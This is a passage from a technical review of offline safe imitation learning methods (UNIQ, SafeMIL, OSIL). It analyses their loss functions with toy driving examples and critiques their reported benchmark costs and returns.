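where r_Q is the reward computed from Q. Hoang and colleagues prove this for penalties that never decrease as the reward rises. A squared penalty does decrease while the reward is negative, but the result still holds, because the penalty doesn't depend on the policy once the reward is fixed.

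Reversing the objective removes its convexity. UNIQ subtracts the best achievable value, which is a convex function of the reward, and adds a convex penalty. The loss is therefore neither convex nor concave in Q, so training may end in a local minimum.

### Using unlabeled samples in place of unsafe ones

The first term of the loss is an average over unsafe behavior, of which the learner has few samples. UNIQ computes it from the unlabeled data with an occupancy correction:

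E_N[r] = E_U[(d_N/d_U) r].

A correction gives an unlabeled sample more weight if its behavior is more common among unsafe drivers than among recorded drivers in general. Under the mixture model, this correction never exceeds 1/α, so no sample can dominate if the estimates are accurate.

UNIQ gets the ratio by dividing the outputs of two classifiers. One is the same as SafeDICE's discriminator, and the other has the labels swapped. Their ideal outputs add up to 1, so the first classifier would be enough to compute the ratio.

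The labeled trajectories are still the only source of information about which behavior is unsafe, so Hoang and colleagues are only partly right that the larger dataset makes the average more accurate.

### Extracting the policy

UNIQ trains its policy by weighted behavioral cloning on the unlabeled data, with the weight exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The softmax of Q is already a policy, but using it directly is risky offline because the network may assign a high Q to an action that never appears in the recordings, and the learner can't try the action to check that estimate.

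Hoang and colleagues state that this step recovers the softmax policy exactly. It does so if every action is equally common in the recordings. Otherwise, cloning multiplies the weight by how often the action occurs, and the result is proportional to

π_U(a|s) exp Q(s,a),

where π_U is the average policy of the recorded drivers. The follow-up method makes this dependence explicit by measuring the policy's randomness relative to the behavior in its data.

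For the junction, with exact frequencies and the penalty r²/2, the steps give:

| | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy correction, d_N/d_U | 0 | 1.10 | 2.17 |
| Learned reward | 2.69 | −1.03 | −2.15 |
| Softmax policy | 0.969 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| After weighted cloning | 0.970 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Safe policy, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

UNIQ goes through the hazard far less often than the safe drivers do, but it also almost never uses the shared road, because unsafe drivers use it too. The objective does not keep the policy from moving farther from the unsafe policy than the safe drivers are. Their distance from the unsafe policy is 1.03, while always taking the detour gives a distance of 2.26.

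The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. It is a setting that UNIQ inherits from inverse Q-learning, though Hoang and colleagues count it as an advantage that UNIQ adds no settings of its own. Doubling the penalty to r² raises the softmax policy's use of the hazard from 0.8 to 11 percent, above the 10 percent limit. Reducing it to 0.1r² creates a local minimum in which the policy goes through the hazard 99.9 percent of the time, because such a policy also differs from the unsafe drivers, who do so only 60 percent of the time.

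### Dependence on the unlabeled data

Hoang and colleagues claim that the occupancy correction makes the outcome theoretically independent of the unlabeled data's quality. This is correct for the corrected term. If the ratio is exact, the average over unsafe behavior is the same whatever else the unlabeled data contain. But the unlabeled data also affect the penalty, through d_U in the distance, and supply all the actions that the policy clones.

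The cloning step keeps the policy on task. Distance from the unsafe demonstrations alone gives no reason to prefer a detour that reaches the destination over driving along the sidewalk or switching off the engine, since both are also very different from what the unsafe drivers did. Cloning rules out the sidewalk if no recorded driver used it, but it can't rule out useless behavior that appears in the recordings.

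Suppose that 5 percent of the unlabeled drivers park at the junction, the rest behave as before, and unsafe drivers never park. The distance is now 2.4 for always taking the detour and 10.9 for always parking, which is higher because dividing by a small d_U makes rare behavior count as especially distant. With exact frequencies, the best policy under UNIQ's objective parks almost every time. Subtracting the unsafe drivers' true contribution, as SafeDICE aims to do, would instead leave a policy that parks 8 percent of the time.

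A neural network that generalizes between similar actions would probably not reach such an extreme. Still, the objection to SafeDICE also applies to UNIQ, and the damage in this example is worse. The experiments leave this unresolved because their unlabeled data come from just two policies, both of which perform the task.

Two ablations indicate that the cloning step is important. When Hoang and colleagues trained on the unsafe demonstrations alone, they tested a version of UNIQ and a method that simply lowered the likelihood of unsafe actions. Both gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy. When they kept the unlabeled data but took the policy directly from Q, performance fluctuated much more during training than with weighted cloning.

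### Results in Safety Gym

The main experiments use two robots, Point and the harder-to-control Car, in the Goal and Button tasks. An algorithm that ignores the cost produced the unsafe trajectories, and SIM, an earlier constrained method by the same group, produced the safe ones. The unlabeled set always has 1,600 trajectories from the unsafe policy, while the number from the safe policy varies. The cost limit is 50 for Car-Button and 25 for the other tasks.

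| Task | Safe trajectories | Cloning: cost | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: cost | SafeDICE: return | UNIQ: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 1,600 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Point-Goal | 400 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Point-Goal | 100 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| Car-Goal | 1,600 | 43.4 | 36.4 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Car-Goal | 400 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
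| Car-Goal | 100 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 53.1 | 35.1 | 34.3 |
| Point-Button | 1,600 | 92.9 | 66.5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Point-Button | 400 | 118.7 | 114.6 | 19.1 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Point-Button | 100 | 130.9 | 128.6 | 55.5 | 30.3 | 14.9 |
| Car-Button | 1,600 | 132.3 | 116.2 | 35.9 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Car-Button | 400 | 191.4 | 198.1 | 65.8 | 21.4 | 5.1 |
| Car-Button | 100 | 223.7 | 232.5 | 144.0 | 24.7 | 14.0 |

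UNIQ has the lowest mean cost in every row and meets the limit in five of the twelve, while SafeDICE meets it in none. But UNIQ's results depend on the unlabeled data. In Car-Goal, its cost rises from 15.4 with 1,600 safe trajectories to 53.1 with 100, which is close to the cost of plain cloning.

The low costs come with low returns. With 1,600 safe trajectories in its unlabeled data, UNIQ has a lower cost and a lower return on all four tasks than a policy Hoang and colleagues cloned from safe demonstrations alone. In Point-Button, for example, UNIQ's cost is 12.2 and its return is 8.8, compared with 29.1 and 16.4 for the safe clone. Hoang and colleagues say returns are low in the Button tasks because avoiding the unsafe actions leaves no high-return options. That can't be the full explanation, since the safe clone gets nearly twice the return without imitating any unsafe demonstrations.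 The drop also occurs in Point-Goal, where safe and unsafe demonstrations have similar returns. Overshooting, as in the junction example, would produce this pattern, because the policy would also give up useful behavior that safe and unsafe demonstrators share.

UNIQ's worst runs do not always have lower costs than those of other methods. In Point-Goal with 1,600 safe trajectories, UNIQ has the lowest mean cost, but its CVaR 10% cost is 101, compared with 95 for SafeDICE and 90 for DWBC. In Point-Button with the same number of safe trajectories, its CVaR 10% cost is 62, compared with 187 for SafeDICE.

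The baselines rank differently here than in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. DWBC has a lower cost than SafeDICE in 11 of the 12 settings, whereas SafeDICE did best in every comparison in its own paper. One reason could be that Hoang and colleagues weight each action by 1/h − 1 instead of 1 − h, which puts far more emphasis on actions the discriminator rates as unlikely to be unsafe. Another baseline, inverse preference learning, is a ranking method that learns Q from pairs of trajectories. It had a higher cost than plain cloning in 11 settings, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to the many pairs in which both trajectories are unsafe.

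The labeled trajectories also differ from the unsafe ones in the unlabeled data. Hoang and colleagues labeled only runs that broke the limit, while the unlabeled set contains all kinds of runs by the unsafe policy. In Car-Goal, the labeled runs have a mean cost of 91, and the unsafe policy averages 62. The two figures are much closer in the Button tasks, at 251 and 246 for Car-Button. This may partly explain why UNIQ improves on cloning much more in Button than in Goal when safe trajectories are scarce.

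### Speed limits and the number of labels

UNIQ does best on two tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which a robot called Cheetah and another called Ant must run without exceeding a speed limit. The unlabeled data combine 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories, and the cost limit is 25. With five labeled trajectories, the results are:

| | Cheetah: cost | Cheetah: return | Ant: cost | Ant: return |
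|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 14 | 2,751 | 19 | 2,830 |
| Unsafe policy | 627 | 3,027 | 624 | 2,972 |
| DWBC | 579 | 3,431 | 495 | 2,210 |
| SafeDICE | 554 | 2,861 | 464 | 2,727 |
| UNIQ | 0 | 2,661 | 13 | 2,838 |

Here UNIQ is as safe as the safe policy and performs the task almost as well. A single labeled trajectory is enough for UNIQ to reach a cost of 0 in Cheetah and 17 in Ant. Compared with the unlabeled data, whose average cost is about 504 in Cheetah and 503 in Ant, SafeDICE removed little or none of the unsafe behavior. These tasks are probably easier for UNIQ because the safe and unsafe policies differ consistently in speed, while in Safety Gym an unsafe run may look normal except for a few contacts.

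In Safety Gym, Hoang and colleagues varied the number of labeled trajectories from 25 to 500, with 400 safe trajectories in the unlabeled data. More labels generally lowered the cost of every method, and lowered UNIQ's the most. With enough labels, UNIQ's cost fell below that of the safe clone even in this less favorable mixture.

The UNIQ paper also includes a test on the SafeDICE demonstrations for Goal and Button, obtained from Jang and colleagues. The test used a mixture of 300 safe and 1,200 unsafe trajectories, plus 100 labeled unsafe ones. UNIQ again had a lower cost than SafeDICE, so its advantage doesn't depend on demonstrations that its own designers produced. However, because 80% of the mixture was unsafe, the test doesn't show whether UNIQ would still have the lower cost if more of the trajectories were safe.

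## SafeMIL, 2025: learning a cost from groups of trajectories

SafeDICE and UNIQ treat every step of a labeled trajectory as an example of unsafe behavior. But a driver who runs a red light may drive safely for the rest of the trip. If the violation takes up 10 of the recording's 1,000 steps, 99 percent of the "unsafe" samples are harmless. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) describes this as a credit assignment problem, because the label shows that a violation occurred but not when it occurred or which behavior caused it.

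Other work on this problem usually uses both safe and unsafe labels. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), an expert labels each trajectory 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the method then distributes that label over the steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) turns binary feedback on trajectories or segments into noisy labels for a classifier. TraCeS learns from accepted and rejected trajectories and keeps collecting new ones as the policy changes. An offline safe imitation learner has only the rejected trajectories and can't collect more.

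SafeMIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, learns a cost ĉ(s,a) between 0 and 1 for each step by comparing groups of trajectories. It then trains a policy by behavior cloning on the unlabeled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost.

### Labels for groups

Multiple instance learning trains a classifier when only groups of examples, called bags, have labels. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina et al., 2016) describes an early application in drug design. A molecule can take many shapes, and chemists can observe whether the molecule has an effect but not which shape produces it. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances. Under the standard rule, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative otherwise.

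A drive is unsafe if at least one of its steps is, so each drive could be treated as a bag and each step as an instance. Learning from safety labels this way would require some drives known to be free of violations, and there are none here. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses the same arrangement to infer the reward of each step from the total return of a trajectory.

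Burnwal and colleagues instead treat each trajectory as an instance and group K randomly drawn trajectories into a bag. "Positive" now means safe, so a bag is positive if it contains at least one safe trajectory and negative if all its trajectories are unsafe. Bags from the labeled set are therefore negative, and bags from the unlabeled set are almost always positive when K is large. This lets the learner label almost all bags correctly without knowing which unlabeled trajectories are safe.

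The bags alone don't identify the unsafe steps, so SafeMIL locates them by scoring the steps of all trajectories with a single cost function. Running red lights is more common in the labeled set, so giving it a high cost helps separate the bags. Giving a high cost to driving straight along an empty road does little to separate them, because that is about as common in both sets.

### The bag score and the loss

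The score of a bag is the average learned cost of its trajectories:

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_{τ in B} Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t,a_t).

SafeMIL draws a bag B_N from the labeled set and a bag B_U from the unlabeled set, and trains ĉ to give B_N the higher score. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, this time on bags:

minimize −log [exp Score(B_N) / (exp Score(B_N) + exp Score(B_U))].

With K = 1, each bag is a single trajectory, and the loss is that of ordinary preference ranking with the reward equal to minus the learned cost. The ranking baseline minimizes the same loss, apart from the discounting and the limited range of ĉ. SafeMIL adds averaging over larger bags to this loss.

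Averaging does not enforce the "at least one" rule. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested five prominent neural network methods and found that all of them could break the rule, for example by treating the absence of something as evidence for a positive label. They warn that such models may fail on new data. This risk matters less for SafeMIL, which does not need to classify bags after training. Carbonneau and colleagues note that averaging weakens the signal when few instances in a bag are positive, but makes a method more tolerant of wrong labels. SafeMIL should therefore have more trouble when safe trajectories are rare.

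SafeMIL's cost also depends only on the current state and action. Early and colleagues give their models a memory because a person's judgment of one step may depend on earlier ones. If a turn is unsafe because the driver didn't signal beforehand, SafeMIL can learn this only if the state records whether the signal was on.

### How often the bags are in the right order

Let p be the safe share of the unlabeled data, which is 1 − α. Burnwal and colleagues state that the labeled bag has the higher score with probability

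1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.3 and K = 8, this probability is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 percent. With the bag size of 128 used in the main experiments, it exceeds 99 percent even if only 4 percent of the unlabeled trajectories are safe.

The formula actually gives the probability that an unlabeled bag contains at least one safe trajectory. The proof infers the order of the scores from the presence of a safe trajectory, assuming that unsafe trajectories have "similar cost". This inference holds if their costs are identical, because a single safe trajectory then lowers its bag's average cost below that of any labeled bag. But if their costs vary, a labeled bag of mild violations can have a lower average cost than an unlabeled bag with one safe trajectory and several severe violations.

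Suppose every safe trajectory costs 10, while unsafe ones cost 100 on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. With p = 0.3, the true costs put the bags in the right order this often:

| Bag size K | Theorem | With varying costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The theorem underestimates how often single trajectories are ordered correctly. It assumes that two unsafe trajectories have equal costs and so treats comparing them as a failure, but when costs vary, the labeled one has the higher cost about half of the time. At K = 8 the theorem overestimates how often the order is right. If an unlabeled bag of eight has exactly one safe trajectory, the order is right only 72 percent of the time.

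Larger bags help mainly by averaging out random variation. The expected gap between the two scores is p times the difference in mean cost between unsafe and safe trajectories, here 0.3 × 90 = 27. The gap does not depend on K, but the random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Bags of 128 work because they contain about 38 safe trajectories. If they contained only one, it would lower the average by only 0.7, and the two scores would be in the right order just 56 percent of the time.

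The theorem is about how bags are ordered under the true costs, so it supports the training labels but does not guarantee that the network learns those costs. Carbonneau and colleagues report that accuracy on bags is only weakly related to accuracy on instances. At the junction, for example, a cost function that penalized the shared road but not the hazard would still put very large bags in the right order, because 40 percent of unsafe drivers take the shared road, compared with 36.4 percent of all unlabeled drivers. Ordering the bags correctly therefore does not rule out the wrong cost function, although the loss would be lower for one that penalized the hazard, since that gives a larger gap.

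### Coarser costs and short segments

Large bags also have a disadvantage, which Burnwal and colleagues do not discuss. As K grows, the difference between the two scores approaches a multiple of

Σ ĉ(s,a) [d_N(s,a) − d_U(s,a)].

Minimizing the loss makes this sum as large as possible, so the ideal cost is 1 for everything more common in the unsafe data than in the unlabeled data, however slightly, and 0 for everything less common. At the junction, the shared road and the hazard would both get a cost of 1. With K = 1, their ideal costs are 0.86 and 1, which still differ slightly. Large bags make the comparisons more reliable but discard information about how strongly the data suggest that an action is unsafe.

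They also do not help when the labels cover the wrong mix of violations. In the earlier red-light camera example, tailgating makes up 20 percent of both datasets, so its terms cancel and nothing in training raises its learned cost.

In practice, the bags contain short segments instead of whole trajectories: 5 steps in the velocity tasks and 10 in the navigation tasks. This saves computation and yields many training examples from 50 labeled trajectories, but some segments of an unsafe trajectory contain no violation. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the labeled bag will still have the higher average cost if K is large enough.

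That is true on average, but the theorem's percentages no longer apply. Suppose one in ten segments of an unsafe drive contains a violation, no segment of a safe drive does, and p is 0.3. A labeled bag of 128 segments then contains 12.8 violations on average and an unlabeled bag 9.0. The labeled bag contains more violations only about 80 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent under the theorem. Training can still succeed because the wrong comparisons partly cancel out over many pairs.

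### From costs to a policy

SafeMIL could keep only the unlabeled trajectories whose learned cost is below some threshold and clone those. But the learned cost has no fixed units, so a designer would have trouble choosing the threshold. Burnwal and colleagues instead clone all unlabeled trajectories with the weight

w(τ) = exp(−C(τ)/β), where C(τ) = Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t,a_t).

SafeMIL sets β to 0.5 on all tasks. A trajectory whose learned cost is 1 higher than another's then gets about a seventh of the other's weight. With γ = 0.99, the cost of a long trajectory can approach 100, so the weights can differ enormously, and the few trajectories with the lowest costs may largely determine the cloned policy.

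At the junction, with a cost of 0 for the detour and 1 for the other two actions, the result depends on β:

| β | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Safe policy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

With β = 0.5, the policy meets the 10 percent limit on the hazard, but it uses the shared road much less than safe drivers do. With β = 1, it exceeds the limit. SafeMIL avoids estimating the unsafe share, but it requires choosing β instead. Burnwal and colleagues report no tests of other values.

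SafeMIL's exponential weights fix the ranking baseline's problem with added constants. Adding a constant to the cost of every step multiplies the weights of equally long trajectories by the same factor, which does not affect the policy. The weights are also always positive, so cloning never pushes a recorded action's probability toward zero without limit.

Discounting is less suitable here. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 300 steps into a drive counts for only about 5 percent as much as the same violation at the start, so a drive that is careful at first and reckless later could keep a high weight.

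### Results on six tasks

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks. In three of them, the simulated bodies Walker, Swimmer and Ant must move as fast as possible within a speed limit. The other three are navigation tasks for the Point robot. Goal1 and Button1 resemble the Goal and Button tasks above, and in Circle2 the robot must circle close to a boundary without crossing it. Each task has 50 labeled unsafe trajectories and 200 unlabeled ones.

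The data leave out trajectories with middling costs, so the safe and unsafe groups differ widely in cost. The safe group's mean cost is between 10 and 16 in every task, while the unsafe group's ranges from 88 in Goal1 to 325 in Walker. This suits a method that relies on the difference between the groups' means.

Each cost below is a method's mean cost minus the mean cost of COptiDICE, the constrained-RL reference. Returns are scaled so that COptiDICE's return is 1. The strongest rival is whichever of DWBC, ranking and SafeDICE has the lowest mean cost.

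| Task | Cloning: cost | Strongest rival: cost | SafeMIL: cost | Cloning: return | Strongest rival: return | SafeMIL: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 (SafeDICE) | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 (ranking) | 10.2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 (ranking) | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Circle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 (ranking) | 39.2 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
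| Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 (ranking) | 5.6 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Button1 | −10.7 | −15.4 (DWBC) | −10.3 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL is clearly best in the velocity tasks. In Walker and Ant it is almost as safe as the reference, which had access to the true costs, and it loses little or no return. Its worst runs are also safer. In Ant, the mean cost of the worst 20 percent is 5 above the reference's, compared with 99 for ranking.

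The navigation results are mixed. In Goal1, SafeMIL has about half the excess cost of cloning, but its return is also lower. Safe and unsafe demonstrations have nearly the same return in this task (22.7 and 23.0), so a preference for safe trajectories does not by itself explain the lower return.

In Circle2, ranking has an excess cost of 4.8, far below SafeMIL's 39.2. In the worst 20 percent of runs, the figures are 28 and 107. Burnwal and colleagues do not explain this result. Ranking uses essentially the same loss with bags of one, so large bags may be harmful in this task, but the two methods also use different segment lengths and cloning weights.

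Burnwal and colleagues call SafeMIL competitive in Button1, where it has the highest mean cost of the five imitation methods. Its cost differs from that of cloning by well within the margin of error, so SafeMIL apparently removed none of the unsafe behavior there. The negative numbers only mean that every method had a lower cost than COptiDICE, which also did badly on the Button task in the SafeDICE experiments.

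### Bag size, segment length and weights

Burnwal and colleagues tried bag sizes of 1, 8, 16, 64 and 128 in Swimmer and Goal1. In Swimmer, the cost fell and then leveled off as the bags grew, as the theorem predicts. In Goal1, bag size made little difference, and bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones.

In Goal1, SafeMIL was safer than the ranking baseline even with K = 1, where the two methods have nearly the same loss. Its advantage there must come from the bounded costs, the cloning weights or the longer segments (10 steps instead of 5) rather than from its bags.

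Another possible explanation for the Swimmer result is that larger bags give the learner far more data in each update. SafeMIL's batch size is 32. If that means 32 pairs of bags, each update uses 8,192 segments with K = 128 but only 64 with K = 1. A comparison with equal numbers of segments would show whether grouping segments into bags helps in itself.

With bags of 128, segments of 1, 5 and 10 steps gave similar costs in both tasks, though longer segments did slightly better in Goal1. This fits the formula for large bags, in which the score is a plain sum over steps, so using shorter segments mostly changes the score's scale.

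Burnwal and colleagues also tested weighting each step by 1 − ĉ(s,a) instead of weighting whole trajectories. Step weights did slightly better in Swimmer and slightly worse in Goal1. In principle, step weights suit the original problem better because they let the policy learn from the harmless parts of an unsafe drive. But these datasets contain only trajectories with very low or very high costs, so discarding whole trajectories loses little. The choice would probably matter more with data from mostly careful drivers who each make an occasional mistake.

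## OSIL, 2026: contrastive losses and a learned long-run cost

OSIL, a later method from the group behind SafeMIL, includes the trajectories with intermediate costs that SafeMIL's tests leave out. Burnwal and colleagues assume only that the unlabeled trajectories perform the task well, and they let the costs vary freely instead of sorting behavior into safe and unsafe.

A made-up speed limit shows why the middle matters. Drivers on one road keep to the limit, go slightly over it or go far over it:

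| | Within the limit | Slightly over | Far over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled unsafe data | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Unlabeled data | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| After subtraction | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |

The last row shows SafeDICE's subtraction with its estimated unsafe share, 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. The subtraction removes the extreme speeding but leaves nearly all the mild speeding, which is only a little more common in the labeled drives than in the unlabeled drives.

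OSIL instead learns a cost for each step and trains a second network to predict the total future cost. It then trains the policy to imitate the unlabeled data, with a penalty on the predicted cost.

### Grouping steps and ranking segments

The cost model's encoder maps each state-action pair to a vector z of length 1, and a linear layer maps z to a cost ĉ(s,a) between 0 and 1. Two losses, added with equal weight, train both parts on five-step segments.

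The first is a contrastive loss. For a step t in a segment of H steps, it is

−(1/(H − 1)) Σ_{t'} log [exp(z_t·z_{t'}/ρ) / Σ_k exp(z_t·z_k/ρ)],

where t' runs over the other steps of the same segment and k over the other steps in the batch. The product z_t·z_k measures similarity and equals 1 for identical vectors. The setting ρ, which is 0.1 in OSIL, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. (The published formula also counts step t itself in the lower sum, which only adds a constant there.)

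In a batch of two segments with two steps each, suppose a step has a similarity of 0.9 with the other step in its segment and 0.2 with both steps of the other segment. Its loss is then 0.002. If its similarity is instead 0.2 with the step in its own segment and 0.9 with one of the steps in the other segment, the loss is 7.0. Training therefore makes steps more similar to those in their own segment and less similar to those in other segments.

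This loss uses no safety labels, so it treats labeled and unlabeled segments alike and pushes two segments apart even if both show the same violation. The technique comes from supervised contrastive learning, which groups examples by class, but this loss groups them by segment.

Any benefit for safety must therefore be indirect. One plausible benefit is that the encoder emphasizes speed, which helps when the constraint is a speed limit. An encoder that puts neighboring steps close together will emphasize features that change slowly, and over five steps a robot's speed hardly changes while its joint angles change a lot. The linear layer also gives similar costs to steps with similar vectors. This smooths the cost over time, but it raises the cost of harmless steps just before and after a violation.

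The second loss separates unsafe from unlabeled behavior. It is SafeMIL's Bradley-Terry loss with one segment per bag:

−log [exp C(τ_N) / (exp C(τ_N) + exp C(τ_U))],

where C(τ) is again the total discounted cost, τ_N is a labeled segment and τ_U an unlabeled one. If every step costs 0.8 in the labeled segment and 0.2 in the unlabeled one, the totals are 3.92 and 0.98, the predicted probability that the labeled segment is worse is 95 percent, and the loss is 0.05. If both segments show the same violation, the totals are equal and the loss is 0.69.

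Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comparisons are wrong, because some unlabeled trajectories are also unsafe. They expect the ranking to hold on average, and the earlier analysis of the ranking baseline supports this, since false pairs weaken the signal without reversing it. In the speeding example, if each drive is a single step, the costs that minimize the loss are 0 within the limit, 0.69 slightly over it and 1 far over it.

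So mild speeding gets an intermediate cost. But the cost reflects how strongly a behavior is associated with the labeled drives, not how dangerous it is. If reckless drivers also honk more often, honking will get a cost too.

### Predicting the cost that lies ahead

A driver who accelerates toward a yellow light has not yet broken any rule. If the car runs the red light three steps later, at a cost of 1, the discounted cost of accelerating is 0.99³ = 0.97. OSIL trains a network called a cost critic, Q(s,a), to predict this future cost. For each recorded step from s to s', it moves Q(s,a) toward the target

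ĉ(s,a) + γ Q(s',π(s')),

by minimizing the squared difference. This is temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction learns from the next one, so the cost of running the light gradually passes back to the acceleration that caused it. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target, which keeps training stable.

The target uses the action that the learned policy would take in s', even if the recorded driver acted differently. The critic therefore predicts the cost of the learned policy and has to be retrained as that policy changes. It also has to estimate the cost of actions that may not appear in the recordings. If it underestimates the cost of one of them, the policy will tend to choose that action, and offline training includes no trials that could reveal the mistake.

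### Cloning in place of a reward

With a cost critic alone, the safest car would probably be one that never moves. A constrained learner would normally prevent this by maximizing reward, but OSIL has no rewards. Burnwal and colleagues use the assumption that the unlabeled data perform well. If π_U is the policy behind those data and J is the expected discounted return, they prove that

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε/(1 − γ)) √(max_s KL(π_U‖π)),

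where ε is the most that a single action can change the return of π. The proof writes the difference in return as a sum of the gains and losses from single actions. In each state, the average gain or loss is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies, and the square root of the KL divergence bounds that distance. Adding up the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

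A policy that stays close to the recorded behavior thus keeps most of that behavior's return, but the guarantee is very loose. Suppose each step earns at most 1, so returns are at most 100 when γ = 0.99, and let ε = 1. If the policy's actions in one state follow a bell curve centered 0.7 standard deviations from the recorded one, the KL divergence there is about 0.25, and the bound allows a loss of 99. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to clone the recorded behavior than as a guarantee of performance.

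OSIL then replaces the largest divergence over all states with the average over recorded states, which turns the objective into plain behavioral cloning. Burnwal and colleagues concede that the two policies may still differ greatly in rare states, but consider this acceptable because the agent will seldom visit them. That argument works better for return than for safety, because accidents often happen in unusual states. A policy trained to act differently from the recorded drivers may also reach different states.

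The complete policy loss is

−E_U[log π(a|s)] + λ E[Q(s,π(s))],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The published formula takes the second average over starting states. Read literally, this would train only the first action of each drive, so the method presumably treats any recorded state as a possible start.

The cost limit b appears in the constrained problem but not in this loss. As in SafeMIL, the learned cost has no fixed units, so the learner could not apply a limit such as 25 unsafe contacts. OSIL instead adjusts the penalty by comparing the policy with the recorded actions:

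λ = λ̄ / mean of exp(Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))).

λ̄ is set to 0.01 for the velocity tasks and 0.005 for navigation. If the policy's actions have a cost 2 higher than the recorded ones everywhere, λ rises to 7.4 times λ̄, and if their cost is 2 lower, it falls to 0.14 times λ̄. This compares the policy with the recorded drivers, many of whom are unsafe.

Burnwal and colleagues write that λ always rises when the policy's actions have a higher average cost than the recorded ones, but a few actions with much lower costs can prevent this. Suppose that, in a batch of 128 samples, the policy's action has a cost 1 higher than the recorded action's in 127 cases and 10 lower in the other. The policy's average cost is then higher, but the exponential of the single large reduction dominates the mean, so λ falls to λ̄/172. Such large differences may be rare, because the Q-values being compared differ only in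 the first action.

### Penalizing future cost and reweighting recorded steps

SafeDICE, UNIQ and SafeMIL all end with weighted cloning, which chooses among recorded actions. OSIL clones every unlabeled step with equal weight, and the penalty pulls against the cloning. For the speeding example, with a single decision and the learned costs above, the resulting policies are:

| λ | Within the limit | Slightly over | Far over |
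|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The penalty reduces both mild and extreme speeding but eliminates neither, because cloning still trains the policy to imitate everything in the data. Subtraction eliminates extreme speeding but leaves mild speeding. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind does, and neither method is given that information.

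A penalty can also push the policy beyond the data. In the earlier steering example, careful drivers average +1 and the unlabeled data averages 0.2. If the policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted cost falls by 2 for each unit of steering to the right, the best center is 0.2 + 2λ. This matches the careful drivers' average when λ = 0.4, but at λ = 1 it is 2.2, an angle that no driver used. Weighted cloning with accurate weights would center the policy at 1.

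However, unlike SafeMIL's alternative of weighting single steps, a penalty on future cost accounts for what happens after an action. Single-step weights would not discourage the acceleration toward the yellow light. SafeDICE also passes information back from later states, but it cannot produce an action that is missing from the recorded data.

### Results on six tasks

Burnwal and colleagues use the same six DSRL tasks as SafeMIL. The unlabeled set contains every trajectory above a 50 percent reward threshold, whatever its cost. The labeled set contains 50 random trajectories that are above the same threshold and in the top 30 percent by cost.

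| Task | Labeled: mean cost | Unlabeled: mean cost | Labeled: mean return | Unlabeled: mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 616 | 125 | 4,007 | 2,810 |
| Swimmer | 155 | 110 | 202 | 158 |
| Ant | 460 | 122 | 2,927 | 2,615 |
| Circle2 | 248 | 130 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Goal1 | 84 | 39 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Button1 | 169 | 85 | 30.7 | 27.2 |

These data are more realistic than SafeMIL's, and in Swimmer they are much harder to separate. In every task, however, the labeled unsafe trajectories have higher returns than the unlabeled ones, so a cost model that learns whatever distinguishes the two sets may penalize good performance. This does no harm in the velocity tasks, where excessive speed is itself the violation, but it could matter in the navigation tasks.

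The results appear mainly as learning curves, averaged over five training runs. The constrained-RL reference is a Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model trained on the same trajectories. OSIL is nearly as safe as this reference in both groups of tasks, without a notable loss of return. In Walker, most of the baselines also learn low-cost behavior. In the other tasks, the ranking method is generally safer than plain cloning and SafeDICE but less safe than OSIL.

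Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL does nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline across all six tasks. They normalize cost so that the reference's cost is zero, so the ratio probably compares how far each method's cost exceeds the reference's. If the reference had a cost of 20, OSIL 25 and the baseline 34, the baseline's excess would be 2.8 times OSIL's, but its total cost would be only 36 percent higher.

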